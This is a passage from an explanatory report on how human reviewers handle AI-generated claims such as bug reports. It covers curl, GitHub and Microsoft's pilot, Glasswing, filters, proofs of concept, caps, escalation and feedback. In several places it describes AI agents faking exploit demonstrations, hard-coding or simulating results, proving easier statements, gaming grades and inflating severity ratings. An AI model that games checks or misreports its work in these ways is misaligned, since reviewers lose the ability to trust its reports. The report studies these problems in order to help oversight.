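The team also raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability. In October, Stenberg said he aimed to "deny and decline more vulnerabilities harder" when they did not hurt any users. He was thinking of flaws that appear only if a program combines curl's options in a way nobody is likely to use.

Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) describes a November email in which Anthropic's scanner sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities. The team accepted five as vulnerabilities but lowered one of them from medium to low severity. It classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs at all. The last report was completely wrong, and its suggested fix would have introduced the flaw it described. So 41 of the 45 reports identified a real problem, but only four of the problems were as serious as the scanner had claimed. Stenberg concluded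 that the reports were of high quality but labeled far too many things as vulnerabilities.

Between 2025 and late 2026, the main question for curl's reviewers shifted from whether a claim was true to whether it mattered. They became stricter about importance even though they had less reason to doubt the reports' accuracy. The volume and triviality of the reports explain the rising rejection rate better than a cry-wolf effect does, though an outside observer who saw only the rate might suspect one. The team has also made its dismissals easier to challenge. Since late October it has assessed less serious reports in public, and in *Scrutinize our assessments* (2026) Stenberg promises to reconsider a dismissal if someone makes a convincing case.

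### How fast trust came back

Distrust of AI-written reports eased at curl within a year. In May 2025, Stenberg had not seen one valid report made with AI help. By AISLE's count, curl had credited it with 24 pull requests and five vulnerabilities by the time the bounty ended in January 2026. In his talk soon afterwards, Stenberg said AI tools had found more than 100 bugs that other methods had missed, but he still complained about the slop in his inbox. By late April he considered the slop problem over.

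Trust in particular tools thus recovered before trust in reports from strangers. The team seems to have distinguished between sources of AI output, which is encouraging for an organisation that replaces an unreliable model with a better one. Such distinctions may be harder to make when one model produces both gamed and genuine work.

The general recovery was also quick. Reports began to improve when curl reopened its HackerOne page on 1 March 2026, and Stenberg announced the change about seven weeks later, which would be after roughly 60 reports at a rate of one every 20 hours. The novices in Lyu and colleagues' blood-cell experiment were still too strict after 120 images, but they were getting no feedback by then. The curl team investigated its reports and usually learned whether each was right. That difference might explain the faster recovery, though a maintainer's public statements are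 a much less precise measure of trust than a criterion calculated from hundreds of answers.

The cause of the improvement is uncertain because, within a few months, the bounty ended, the project moved its reports from HackerOne to GitHub and back, and the AI models improved. In *curl security moves again* (late February 2026), Stenberg reported far fewer submissions but could not tell whether the end of the bounty or the change of platform was responsible.

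The slop did not come back when curl returned to HackerOne without a bounty, so the platform alone probably didn't cause it. Maintainers of more than two dozen other projects also told Stenberg that they were seeing more and better reports, which the end of curl's bounty cannot explain. Improved models are the most likely common cause. Money may still matter, since Google was offering rewards when it found in October 2026 that most of the reports it received were invalid.

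Curl's experience was also not typical. HackerOne's co-founder Rice, in *The Vulnerability Apocalypse Is a Remediation Crisis*, reports that submissions across the platform rose by 76% in the year to March 2026, while the valid share stayed at about a quarter. Many reviewers there may never have had a period when nearly every report was false. Almost everything known about trust at curl comes from one unusually open maintainer, who works on the project full-time and had assessed reports for years before the flood of AI-written ones. A reviewer with less experience and time might have given up on AI-written reports in 2025 and never discovered that they had improved.

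## Reducing false claims before they reach a reviewer

Curl's team had to judge nearly everything that people sent it, but an organisation can change what its reviewers receive. It can make tasks harder to game, so that fewer false claims are produced, or close a bounty, which removes one reason to send them. It can also filter out remaining false claims, demand evidence that is quick to check, or limit how many claims each reviewer gets.

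### The GitHub and Microsoft pilot

Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a pilot in which GitHub and its parent company, Microsoft, reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 private reports for six open-source projects. According to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a Microsoft model scanned the code, and GitHub's security researchers removed duplicates. Before the maintainers received any reports, seven Microsoft researchers then checked by hand that each remaining flaw was real and worked out a fix, spending about two days on each project.

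By 15 November 2026, maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 reported flaws (about 56%), so at least that share of the reports was presumably right. 商傳媒 does not give the number that proved wrong. The other 44 may include both false reports and genuine flaws that nobody has had time to fix. A maintainer of Netty, one of the six projects, said the bottleneck was now fixing flaws rather than finding them.

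The pilot probably saved maintainers a great deal of reading. A maintainer of ImageMagick, another of the projects, said that reading and understanding a security report usually took 30 minutes to an hour. At that rate, 2,000 raw findings would take 1,000 to 2,000 hours, and 99 reports would take about 50 to 100. But Microsoft's researchers had to do the checking instead, for up to 84 working days in total if all seven worked on every project. That is worthwhile when a rich company does the work for volunteers. A company that reviews its own agents gains less, unless its first checkers are cheaper or more expert than its final reviewers.

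### How a filter changes the errors

Suppose 100 of 1,000 claims are genuine, and a filter removes 90% of the false claims and 10% of the genuine ones. It passes on 90 genuine claims and 90 false ones, so the genuine share rises from 10% to 50%. The table shows how a reviewer with a d-prime of 2 judges these claims when missing a genuine claim and accepting a false one matter equally. In the last column, the reviewer does not realise that the genuine share has risen and keeps the old cut-off.

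| | No filter | Filter, best cut-off | Filter, old cut-off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claims to read | 1,000 | 180 | 180 |
| Genuine findings that the filter removes | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Genuine findings that the reviewer dismisses | 54 | 14 | 49 |
| All misses | 54 | 24 | 59 |
| False acceptances | 16 | 14 | 2 |

The filter more than halves missed findings and slightly reduces false acceptances when reviewers use the best cut-off for evidence. If they keep the old cut-off, they miss more findings than they would without a filter. A filter therefore does little to reduce missed findings unless reviewers learn that they can now demand less evidence.

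The example also assumes that the reviewer's evidence is independent of the filter's. If both rely on the same signs, such as whether the tests pass, the false claims that survive the filter will look much like genuine ones. If the reviewer's d-prime fell to 1 as a result, the reviewer would make 66 errors (38 misses and 28 false acceptances), only slightly fewer than the 70 without a filter.

The filter's misses are harder to discover than the reviewer's because the reviewer never receives those findings. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false acceptance, the best policy after filtering produces about 11 misses, but 10 of them happen in the filter, so the reviewer's own record would look excellent. A critic of AI filters for security reports objects, in a mailing-list message hosted by Openwall (2026), that nobody fixes the flaw if the filter removes a genuine report. The critic adds that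 the filter may run on the same error-prone model that wrote the false reports.

Finding these misses would again take a large random sample, because only 10 of the 820 claims the filter removed in the example were genuine. Ndichu and colleagues recommend comparing filters by how much they shorten the queue at a fixed miss rate, and testing them on alerts that came after the ones used to build them. Few of the 87 core studies in their survey tested a system in real operation.

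According to InfoQ (2026), Microsoft reports that MDASH, the scanning system behind the pilot, found 96% of past vulnerabilities in one Windows component and 100% in another. Those flaws may be easier to detect than unknown ones because people had already found them. The figures also do not measure how many genuine findings the pilot's human checkers rejected.

### When most claims are already genuine

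The same filter would be much less useful if most claims were genuine. If 900 of 1,000 claims were genuine, it would remove 90 false claims and 90 genuine ones. In the earlier example, it removed 81 false claims for every genuine one.

Some AI systems now produce findings that are mostly valid. In an early update on Project Glasswing, its programme for finding flaws in important software, Anthropic reported on 1,752 findings that its model Claude Mythos Preview had rated high or critical in severity. Outside security firms checked most of them, and 90.6% were valid. Only 62.4% proved to be of high or critical severity, so reviewers still had to correct many of the model's ratings.

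The 90.6% may overstate how useful the findings were to maintainers. On its disclosure dashboard, Anthropic (2026) counts a finding as a true positive even if it duplicates a known one or the maintainers decline to fix it.

Careful checking also caused delay. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, calculated that after nearly five months, fewer than 10% of about 26,000 findings had reached a maintainer. Someone had patched 18 of the flaws before Anthropic reported them. Anthropic described human review as the bottleneck, though it also considers maintainers' workload when contacting them.

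*Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026) describes Anthropic's OSS Scanner, which sends reports that no human has reviewed to projects that opt in. A filter that removed false reports would have spared curl's team at most four of the 45 reports it received from this service in November.

### A counterexample that anyone can check

Some evidence is so decisive that a reviewer's suspicion hardly matters. The Jacobian conjecture is a famous problem about maps that use polynomials to turn a list of complex numbers into another list of the same length. The Jacobian determinant of such a map shows whether it is reversible near each point. The conjecture held that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the whole map is reversible, so two different inputs never give the same output.

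In 2026, the AI model Fable helped show that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three dimensions. Tao (2026) writes out the counterexample map in full in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*. A sceptic has to confirm that the map's Jacobian determinant is always −2 and that three particular inputs all give the output (−1/4, 0, 0). For an input (a, b, c), the last number in the output is 2a − 3a²b − a³c. This is 0 for the input (0, 0, −1/4), and for (1, −3/2, 13/2) it is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. The remaining calculations are longer but just as routine.

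A mathematician would have had good reason to doubt the claim before checking it. Tao notes that 1,329 coefficients have to cancel, while a general polynomial of the same degree has only 120 that one can choose, so a brute-force search would be very unlikely to find an example. But he calls the verification "extremely quick", and it works equally well for someone who has just read a hundred false proofs.

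Signal detection theory gives the same answer. Suppose a reviewer thinks only one claim in a million is genuine, and accepting a false claim is as bad as dismissing a genuine one. With a d-prime of 2, the best cut-off is 7.9, and the reviewer would dismiss almost every genuine claim. With a d-prime of 10, the best cut-off is 6.4, and the reviewer would accept more than 99.9% of genuine claims.

Computer-checked proofs extend this to arguments too long to check by hand. A program verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim, because an agent could prove something easier than it was asked to. The Jacobian counterexample likewise settles the question only for three or more dimensions, and the conjecture remains open in two.

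### Working exploits and held-out tests

The nearest equivalent for a security flaw is a proof of concept, a program or input that triggers the flaw. CyberScoop reports that GitHub wants bug bounty submitters to confirm that a flaw can be exploited in realistic conditions. This moves much of the work from the reviewer to the submitter, who can often use AI to do it.

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AnyPoC*, warn that AI agents asked to demonstrate a reported bug may fake this evidence too, by writing programs that look plausible but do not work or by inventing the output. Their system therefore has one agent check the report's facts, another write and run a demonstration, and a third rerun it independently. In one case, a report claimed that code broke a rule of the Rust programming language. The first agent compared two versions of Rust's documentation, found that the rule had changed,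 and correctly rejected the report.

AnyPoC rejected 9.7 times as many false reports as ordinary coding agents did and produced 37% more valid demonstrations of real bugs. Zhao and colleagues also ran it on more than 2,000 unverified reports about large programs such as Firefox and Chromium. It demonstrated 121 new bugs, 108 of which developers had confirmed. Maintainers who received only those 121 reports would have had little reason to become cynical.

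Even running a demonstration is not always enough. *PoC-Gym* (2026) tested AI-written exploits for 20 known flaws in Java programs. Many seemed to work only because the agent had hard-coded the result or simulated the flaw, and exposing these required tracing which code had run. A demonstration is therefore decisive only if it runs on the real program and the reviewer, or a tool the agent can't alter, confirms that it reached the flaw.

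Requiring a demonstration with every report would also make reviewers miss real flaws. *Ulysses* (2026) estimates that about half of a sample of published security advisories lacked a working exploit. Some of the people who reported those flaws could no doubt have built one if required, but others could not. *Antiproof* (2026) notes that automatic checks can wrongly accept or wrongly reject a report when the program needs special hardware or another company's login system, which are hard to simulate accurately. A missing or failed demonstration is a reason to investigate further or to lower a report's priority, but it does not show that the flaw is imaginary.

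A fresh held-out test can also check claims about general performance. If an agent reports that its program predicts house prices accurately, a reviewer can run the program on sales the agent has never seen. The result is weaker evidence than a proof, since in Gabor and colleagues' study some shortcuts passed the held-out tests and some legitimate programs failed them. The test also has to stay secret, so a team that shows agents the results and lets them try again will eventually need a new one.

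### Claims that have no decisive check

An agent can demonstrate that a program has a flaw, but it can rarely demonstrate that there are none. No single run can confirm a report that a payroll program has no serious security holes, for example. Zhao and colleagues state that they do not attempt such proofs because they are so difficult for large systems. The same problem affects claims that a model is safe or that a bug fix has no harmful side effects.

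Other claims depend on judgement. In *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, Lamb (2026), who helps maintain the database software Apache DataFusion, reports still seeing many AI-written changes that are technically correct but solve the wrong problem, or one that nobody has. Even if such a change passes all the tests, the maintainers still have to decide whether they want it.

Reviewers may also disagree about the right answer. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, language models played three kinds of reviewer and judged the same 125 actions by a coding agent. The pragmatic reviewer rated 87 safe, while the cautious one rated only 45 safe. These reviewers were simulated, but real managers plausibly differ in how much risk they will tolerate. When the right answer is disputed, a reviewer has little choice but to rely partly on the agent's record, so frequent gaming can do the most damage in these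 cases.

### Limits on what each person can send

In June 2026, GitHub began to let projects cap how many pull requests an outsider can have open at once (GitHub, 2026). Someone who reaches the limit has to close one, or wait for a maintainer to merge one, before opening another. Maintainers can exempt people they trust, and drafts do not count towards the limit. According to GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*, pull requests opened by a person's AI agent count towards that person's limit, so the cap can work even when nobody knows whether AI wrote a change. This is useful because contributors disclosed AI use in only 13.9% of the slop pull requests that Raskin and colleagues studied.

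The main argument for a cap on submissions is that it makes contributors choose their best work, but it is uncertain whether they can. Suppose someone has ten changes, only one of which is good, and may send three. If they can recognise the good one, the share of good changes sent rises from one in ten to one in three. If they choose at random, the share stays at one in ten on average, and there is a 70% chance that the good change is left out. Either way, the reviewer reads three changes instead of ten. An AI agent that chose the three with the highest test scores might do worse than chance, because it could select the gamed ones.

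GitHub gives no measurements of the feature's effect. It does quote maintainers who like the feature, though a company will naturally quote satisfied users. One of them, who works on AutoGPT, says the cap has made the team want to review pull requests again, which matters if discouraged reviewers dismiss changes without reading them properly.

Capping each outsider's pull requests did not stop DataFusion's backlog from growing. Its open pull requests rose from about 300 in the summer of 2026 to 500 by mid-October, and one account had opened 12 in under three hours. The project limited outsiders to three each, asked AI agents not to contribute without meaningful human oversight, and began to close neglected pull requests more quickly. On 1 December, Lamb reported that the number was still climbing. It might have climbed faster without the cap, but the cap did not limit how many accounts could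 contribute, and the monthly number of first-time contributors had more than tripled between June and October.

A cap can also block people it wasn't meant to stop, as Apple's limit did when it delayed five reports from Bynario. Exempting trusted contributors helps people with a track record, but capable newcomers still have to wait.

### Sending fewer decisions to a tired reviewer

A company that oversees its own agents can also limit how many decisions it sends to a person. *Oversight Has a Capacity* uses a simulation to estimate how many to send. An automated guard gives each of 125 agent actions a risk score, allows those below a threshold, and sends the rest to a human reviewer to approve or stop. The author had labelled 83 of the actions as dangerous enough to need approval or a ban.

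The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes until it reaches a set capacity. After that, its chance of judging a dangerous action correctly falls by two percentage points with each review, to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25, it reaches that minimum after 65 reviews. The guard lets dangerous actions through itself if it escalates too few, but escalating too many tires the reviewer and makes it more likely to approve dangerous ones.

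| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the guard escalates everything |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In this simulation, escalating everything is always less safe than escalating about two thirds of the actions. Doubling the reviewer's capacity helps even more. A reviewer with a capacity of 50 who receives every action lets through 39% of the dangerous ones, compared with 42% for a reviewer with a capacity of 25 at the best setting. Hiring a second reviewer or scheduling breaks might therefore help more than adjusting the guard.

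The simulation involved no human reviewers, and its result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way. Real reviewers make mistakes even when fresh, and they recover after a rest. The simulation also used unusually hard actions, most of them dangerous, so the best share to escalate in ordinary work could be very different. It supports the general point that extra reviews can do harm, but its percentages don't show how many actions a real team should escalate.

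The simulated reviewer tires but never becomes suspicious, so the simulation cannot show whether escalating fewer actions would restore lost trust.

### Choosing between the remedies

| Remedy | Genuine share of what the reviewer gets | Reviewer's sensitivity | Reviewer's attention | How it can lose genuine findings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Filtering | Rises if the filter is accurate | Unchanged, or lower if the filter uses the same evidence | Saved, though first checkers may spend more | The filter removes them, or holds them up |
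| Decisive checks | Rises if senders must pass the check first | Rises greatly | Saved if the check is quick | Some genuine flaws are hard to demonstrate |
| Caps on senders | Rises only if senders choose well | Unchanged | Saved, unless more senders arrive | Good work waits or never gets sent |
| Escalating fewer actions | Rises if the guard's scores are accurate | Higher if the reviewer is less tired | Saved | The guard lets dangerous actions through |

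Decisive checks are the best remedy where they exist, because they help even a reviewer who has become far too suspicious. Without them, filtering claims or capping their number helps more when most claims are false or reviewers are overloaded than when the claims are good but reviewers still distrust them.

An organisation could reduce the worst misses by letting potentially critical claims bypass the filter, but it should not rely on the AI system's own severity ratings to select them. In Garrity's analysis of Glasswing findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. If Claude's rating alone had decided which of these findings could bypass the filter, more than nine in ten would have done so.

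## Changing how findings are shown and how reviewers get feedback

Filters and caps change which claims reach a reviewer. An organisation can also change how it presents those claims or what it tells reviewers after each decision. Researchers have tested such changes on alarms, forecasts and medical images, but apparently never on gamed AI output.

### Alarms with more than one level

A plain alarm is either on or off, so an event that is 20% likely and one that is 95% likely can set off the same red light. In 1988, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested a likelihood display, which shows how likely the event is to be real. People did a tracking task while judging whether four numbers on a screen came from a "signal". The display helped them divide their attention between the two tasks and did not necessarily add to their mental load.

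In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk (2014) gave 44 students the same kind of simulated chemical plant that Manzey and colleagues had used, but the students had no way to check an alert. Every alarm system raised 68 alerts per 100 containers, and 43% of them were true. The systems differed only in how finely they graded the alerts.

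| Display | Alerts raised | Share true | Alerts answered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One level | 68 red | 43% | 38 |
| Two levels | 16 red | 88% | 16 |
| | 52 yellow | 29% | 12 |
| Three levels | 16 red | 88% | 16 |
| | 18 amber | 50% | 12 |
| | 34 yellow | 18% | 1 |

Students with graded alerts made fewer needless repairs, but they did not reliably miss fewer faults. Grading shifted the cry-wolf effect to the weakest alerts. With three levels, students ignored 33 of the 34 yellow alerts, about six of which were true.

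A one-level alarm with a higher threshold may work better than graded alerts. *Do we really need more stages?* compared them and found that people with the stricter alarm missed the fewest faults, even though it didn't sound for more of them, presumably because they believed it when it did. Wickens and Colcombe found no benefit from giving pilots a middle level of alert.

In theory, grading AI claims could reduce both misses and false acceptances. Suppose again that 100 of 1,000 claims are genuine, the reviewer has a d-prime of 2 and both errors matter equally. Without grades, the best cut-off produces 54 misses and 16 false acceptances. Now suppose a grading system labels 100 claims as promising and 60 of them are genuine, leaving 40 genuine claims among the other 900. A reviewer who uses the best cut-off for each group makes about 35 misses and 13 false acceptances. This works only if the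 label draws on evidence that the reviewer does not already have, which gives the reviewer and the label together a higher sensitivity than the reviewer alone.

About 28 of those 35 misses are in the low-graded group. A team that cares most about critical findings would therefore have to stop its reviewers from automatically dismissing findings with the lowest grade. It should also base the grades on how similar claims held up when people checked them, not on the agent's own ratings. Even then, an agent in training could learn to produce whatever earns the top grade.

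### Probabilities and recommendations

A display can give a probability, such as "70% likely to be genuine", or recommend what to do. Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, compared the two in a game with 240 students. In each of 100 rounds, players either paid a fixed cost (75 tokens for half of them, 25 for the rest) or risked losing 100 tokens. All players knew the loss would occur about half the time. Depending on their group, they also saw the exact chance of a loss in that round, a recommendation, both or neither.

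Paying was worthwhile when the chance of a loss was above 75% in the expensive version or 25% in the cheap one. The table shows how often players made the choice the forecast supported.

| Situation | No forecast | Probability | Recommendation | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expensive protection, worth buying | 22% | 88% | 62% | 82% |
| Expensive protection, not worth buying | 77% | 81% | 86% | 83% |
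| Cheap protection, worth buying | 70% | 78% | 87% | 83% |
| Cheap protection, not worth buying | 28% | 94% | 68% | 91% |

Probabilities were better at moving people away from their default. When protection was expensive, the sensible default was to take the risk, and probabilities got far more people to protect themselves when they should. Recommendations were better at keeping people protected when protection was cheap and the default was to pay for it. Giving people both probabilities and recommendations kept most of the benefit of each.

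A reviewer who expects most claims to be false is like a player in the expensive version, because both do nothing by default. Showing such a reviewer a probability should therefore prevent more misses than just recommending an investigation. Probabilities mainly improve sensitivity. The average rates in the expensive version imply a d-prime of roughly 1.4 with recommendations, 2.1 with probabilities and 1.9 with both. In LeClerc and Joslyn's road-salting experiment, people also made better decisions when they saw the probability.

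Showing probabilities weakened the cry-wolf effect but did not remove it. In every format, players became less willing to leave the default as they saw more forecasts turn out wrong. Bolton and Katok estimated that, when players should have left the default, each wrong forecast they had seen reduced their odds of doing so by about 5% if they were shown probabilities and about 9% if they were shown only recommendations. In a follow-up with 118 students, explaining how the recommendation was calculated did not substitute for showing the probability.

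The probabilities in the game were exact, but estimates for AI claims would be rougher. Reviewers would presumably stop using the estimates if only 20% of the claims labelled 60% likely turned out to be genuine.

### "Cancer present" or "cancer likely"

Hedged wording is a poor substitute for a real probability. *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) reports four experiments in which 152 students in total searched mammograms for cancers. Each student saw 300 images, 30 of which showed a cancer. A computer prompt flagged 20 of those 30 and 90 of the 270 healthy images, so only 18% of its flags were right. The flag read "Cancer Present" in two experiments and "Cancer Likely" in the other two. The researchers also varied whether unflagged images had no message or an explicit one, such as "Cancer Absent".

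Students missed the fewest cancers, without reporting more false alarms, when the message was "Cancer Present" and appeared only on flagged images. Across the four experiments, d-prime was slightly higher with "present" than with "likely".

"Likely" may have failed to help because it appeared on every flagged image, so it could not separate strong suspicions from weak ones. It was also untrue, since more than four in five flagged images were healthy. The definite wording also had a drawback, since it widened the gap between students' miss rates for flagged and unflagged cancers, which suggests that they relied more on the computer.

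Putting a message on every image increased misses overall. A team that displays gaming flags might therefore do better to show no message on unflagged outputs than to mark them "no gaming found". Labeling every doubtful claim with something like "probably false" might also discourage reviewers from looking for the few that are genuine.

This evidence is fairly weak. Patterson and Kunar compared separate groups of students. In one of the "likely" experiments, the students missed more of the flagged cancers than of the unflagged ones, and Patterson and Kunar could not explain why. The students also got no feedback during the main task, so they had little chance to learn how often the prompt was wrong. "Cancer Present" might lose its advantage after months of false prompts.

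Another change is to show where each piece of evidence comes from, which reduced wrongful rejections by the model overseers in Chen and colleagues' study. Those overseers were at least reviewing AI output, though its errors were planted and did not come from specification gaming.

### Feedback on cases with known answers

Reviewers adjust their criterion in response to feedback, so an organisation could try to shift it by changing the feedback without changing the work. Epping and colleagues tried this on DiagnosUs, where people compete to label medical images. The 290 participants judged whether white blood cells were blasts, for prizes of $1 to $30.

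A third of the images had known answers. Participants learned the right answer after each of these, and only these counted towards the prizes. The other two thirds stood in for real work. The researchers randomly divided the platform's users into four groups. Blasts made up 20% of the known-answer images in two groups and 50% in the other two, but 20% of the remaining images in all four. Within each pair of groups with the same share of blasts, one group answered yes or no and the other used a slider to give a probability.

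When 20% of the feedback images showed blasts, individuals missed about 35–40% of the blasts in the real work and wrongly reported 10–15% of the other cells. When 50% did, they missed fewer blasts but wrongly reported more of the other cells, which brought the two error rates much closer together. This suggests that their criterion for reporting a blast changed. The 50% feedback also raised the share of blasts among all the images participants saw from 20% to 30%, which may explain part of the effect.

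Balanced feedback is a good idea only when misses are especially harmful. It encourages reviewers to use the cut-off that suits an even mix. In the earlier example with 10% genuine claims, that cut-off more than doubled a reviewer's errors, but it was close to ideal if a miss was ten times as bad as a false acceptance. Epping and colleagues advise keeping two sets of known cases, one that matches the real mix for measuring performance and another with whatever mix gives the most useful feedback.

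### Correcting the answers afterwards

When people give probabilities, an organisation can also correct the answers after it collects them. Epping and colleagues used this formula, where p is the stated probability and f(p) is the corrected one:

ln(f(p) / (1 − f(p))) = α × ln(p / (1 − p)) + β

The fraction p / (1 − p) is the odds. Changing α makes all the answers more or less extreme, and changing β moves them all up or down. (This β is unrelated to the beta of signal detection theory.) For example, if α is 1 and β is 1.1, an answer of 25% becomes 50%. The researchers chose α and β to fit the known-answer images and then applied them to the rest.

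They corrected each person's answers separately, averaged nine people's corrected answers for each image, and then corrected the average. The table gives approximate results for the groups whose feedback contained 20% blasts. An image counted as a reported blast if its final probability was above 50%.

| Method | Blasts missed | Other cells wrongly reported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One person, uncorrected | 35–40% | 10–15% |
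| One person, corrected | 60% | 3% |
| Nine people voting yes or no | 28% | Under 3% |
| Nine people, corrected individually | 55% | Under 3% |
| Nine people, corrected individually and as a group | 9% | 3% |

Correcting individuals alone made misses much worse. Epping and colleagues note that such corrections can be unstable when each person has judged few cases with known answers. Someone who judged the minimum of 200 images would have seen only about 67 with known answers, 13 of them blasts.

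The higher miss rate may not reflect bad judgement. The uncorrected error rates imply a sensitivity (d-prime) of about 1.5. When 20% of cases are genuine and misses and false alarms matter equally, an ideal judge with that sensitivity would miss 57% of the genuine cases. The correction seems to have made individuals' answers better suited to minimising total errors, although a clinic would want a different goal.

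Averaging those cautious answers left too many blasts below 50%. In one example, about three quarters of the images with an average between 29% and 43% were blasts. The group correction moved many of these above 50% but kept the images in the same order, so it changed only the criterion. The improvement in sensitivity came from combining nine people's judgements.

Getting nine opinions on each AI claim would usually take too much reviewer time. If a claim takes half an hour to read, nine reviewers need 4.5 hours in total. Using nine AI models instead would save reviewer time, but they might share the same mistakes, as the two judges in Prasad and colleagues' study did. The method seems best suited to quick first judgements. A team would also have to refit the formula whenever a new model changed the share of genuine claims.

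Misses can also spread from reviewers to automated systems. When Epping and colleagues trained image-recognition models on the yes-or-no labels from the 20% groups, the models missed 24% of blasts, nearly as many as the 28% missed in the labels. A gaming monitor trained on reviewers' verdicts could learn their excessive suspicion in the same way.

### Seeding a review queue

To give reviewers this kind of feedback, a team would mix cases with known answers into the ordinary queue and reveal each answer after the reviewer's verdict. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* proposes planting known errors in agents' output and sending reviewers who miss them for a break or retraining. A team that plants only errors can't tell whether reviewers are dismissing genuine findings, so it would have to plant some genuine findings too.

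Cases with known answers can show how well people review AI output. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, and some of those ratings contained planted errors. The experts caught 44% of the errors and objected to 10% of the correct outputs, which implies a d-prime of about 1.1. They did not always act on the errors they caught. They revised 21% of their own ratings where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right. A seeding scheme should therefore record both whether reviewers believe a finding and whether they act on it.

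A reviewer's score on known cases also depends on how much time they have. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) planted errors in AI-written financial summaries and had a Claude model check the summaries against company accounts. The model caught none of the errors with no look-ups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine. If human reviewers miss many planted findings, a manager should check whether they had time to investigate before concluding that they are too suspicious.

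Adding known cases can create considerable extra work. Suppose a team receives 100 claims a week, ten of them genuine, and spends half an hour on each. At the DiagnosUs ratio of one known case for every two incoming claims, the team would add 50 known cases, half genuine and half gamed. Reading them would take 25 hours a week, on top of the 50 hours spent on incoming claims. The genuine share of the queue would rise from 10% to 23%.

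Planting fewer cases each week means waiting longer for useful measurements. If reviewers miss about half of the genuine findings, the team needs about 100 planted ones to measure the miss rate to within ten percentage points. The scheme above would supply them in four weeks. Planting five genuine and five gamed cases a week would add only five hours of reading, but the same measurement would take 20 weeks. Even 100 cases would give only a rough estimate for each member of a large team.

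Good cases may also be hard to find. The 81 vulnerabilities that curl's bounty programme had confirmed would last just over three weeks at 25 a week. Reviewers might remember flaws that the project had already published, so someone would have to plant new ones in a copy of the code. The reports would need to look like the agent's usual work, or reviewers would learn to recognise them. The system would also have to reveal that a warning was planted before anyone delayed a release or alerted customers because of it.

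Seeding can harm the relationship between reviewers and their employer. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* warns that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that an employer could reuse the results to judge their performance. Reviewers might then aim for a good score on the planted cases, for example by accepting anything that resembles one.

Seeding mainly lets reviewers adjust their criterion. It could also improve their sensitivity if they learn why each answer was right, such as which file revealed the gaming. Writing an explanation for each case would add work, and the explanations would become outdated as agents found new ways to game.

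### False feedback and motivation

Researchers have also reduced misses by lying to people about their performance. In *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025), people searched 500 mammograms, 20 of which contained cancer. After each block, the researchers told one group of 20 people that they were missing about 40% of cancers while most people missed 20%. They told another group that they were doing better than average, and told a control group nothing.

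People told they were doing badly missed fewer cancers than the control group but reported more cancers that weren't there. Their criterion changed, but their sensitivity did not reliably change. They also spent longer on images without a cancer. Praise had no detectable effect on errors. In a second experiment, the researchers falsely told people that they were making too many errors of both kinds. These people wrongly reported more cancers than a control group and did not miss reliably fewer.

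The main objection is that an employer should not deceive its staff about how well they do their jobs. Reviewers who believe the lie cannot judge their own work properly, and may accept more false claims without knowing why. If they discover the lie, they have good reason to distrust all later feedback, including true results from planted cases. Participants in the experiment who were told they were doing badly also reported the least effort and motivation, so the lie may discourage reviewers even if no one discovers it.

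True information can have a similar effect to a small lie, so the lie may not be justified even if it would prevent a fatal mistake. Kunar and colleagues cite earlier work by Wolfe and colleagues in which accurate feedback on a set of trials with many targets reduced misses when targets were otherwise rare. Balanced feedback also misleads reviewers if the organisation hides the mix, though less seriously than a lie would. The organisation could tell reviewers that the feedback cases contain more genuine findings than the real queue, but this might weaken the effect.

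Explaining why the work matters is another honest method. In another of Kunar and colleagues' experiments, 20 people read a passage about the harm of misdiagnosis and the importance of searching carefully, and 20 others read a neutral one. The first group missed fewer cancers, with no detectable increase in wrong reports. The researchers attribute this to a change in criterion.

A signed promise to do one's best had less consistent effects. It reduced misses and improved sensitivity when people searched for a letter T among Ls, but had no detectable effect when they searched mammograms. Kunar and colleagues suggest that people who look for cancer may already be motivated enough. Professional reviewers of AI output might also be motivated enough already, so reminding them of the stakes might achieve little. Unlike busy reviewers, the participants in these experiments also had nothing else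 to do.

### Breaks, rotation and workload

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* also recommends enforced breaks, moving reviewers between tasks, and sharing long-running or high-stakes oversight among several people. It is a position paper and does not test these ideas. The best support for reducing workload is Manzey and colleagues' finding that people checked fewer alarms when they had an extra task. The extra task affected whether people investigated at all, which criterion and d-prime do not fully describe.

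The evidence for breaks is less clear. Attention often declines during long laboratory tasks, but Kunar and colleagues cite research suggesting that this may not happen when medical experts read real mammograms. Rotation also has a drawback, because it takes reviewers off projects they know well, where they can recognise harmless flags quickly. A team could compare error rates on planted cases early and late in a shift before deciding how often to rotate reviewers.
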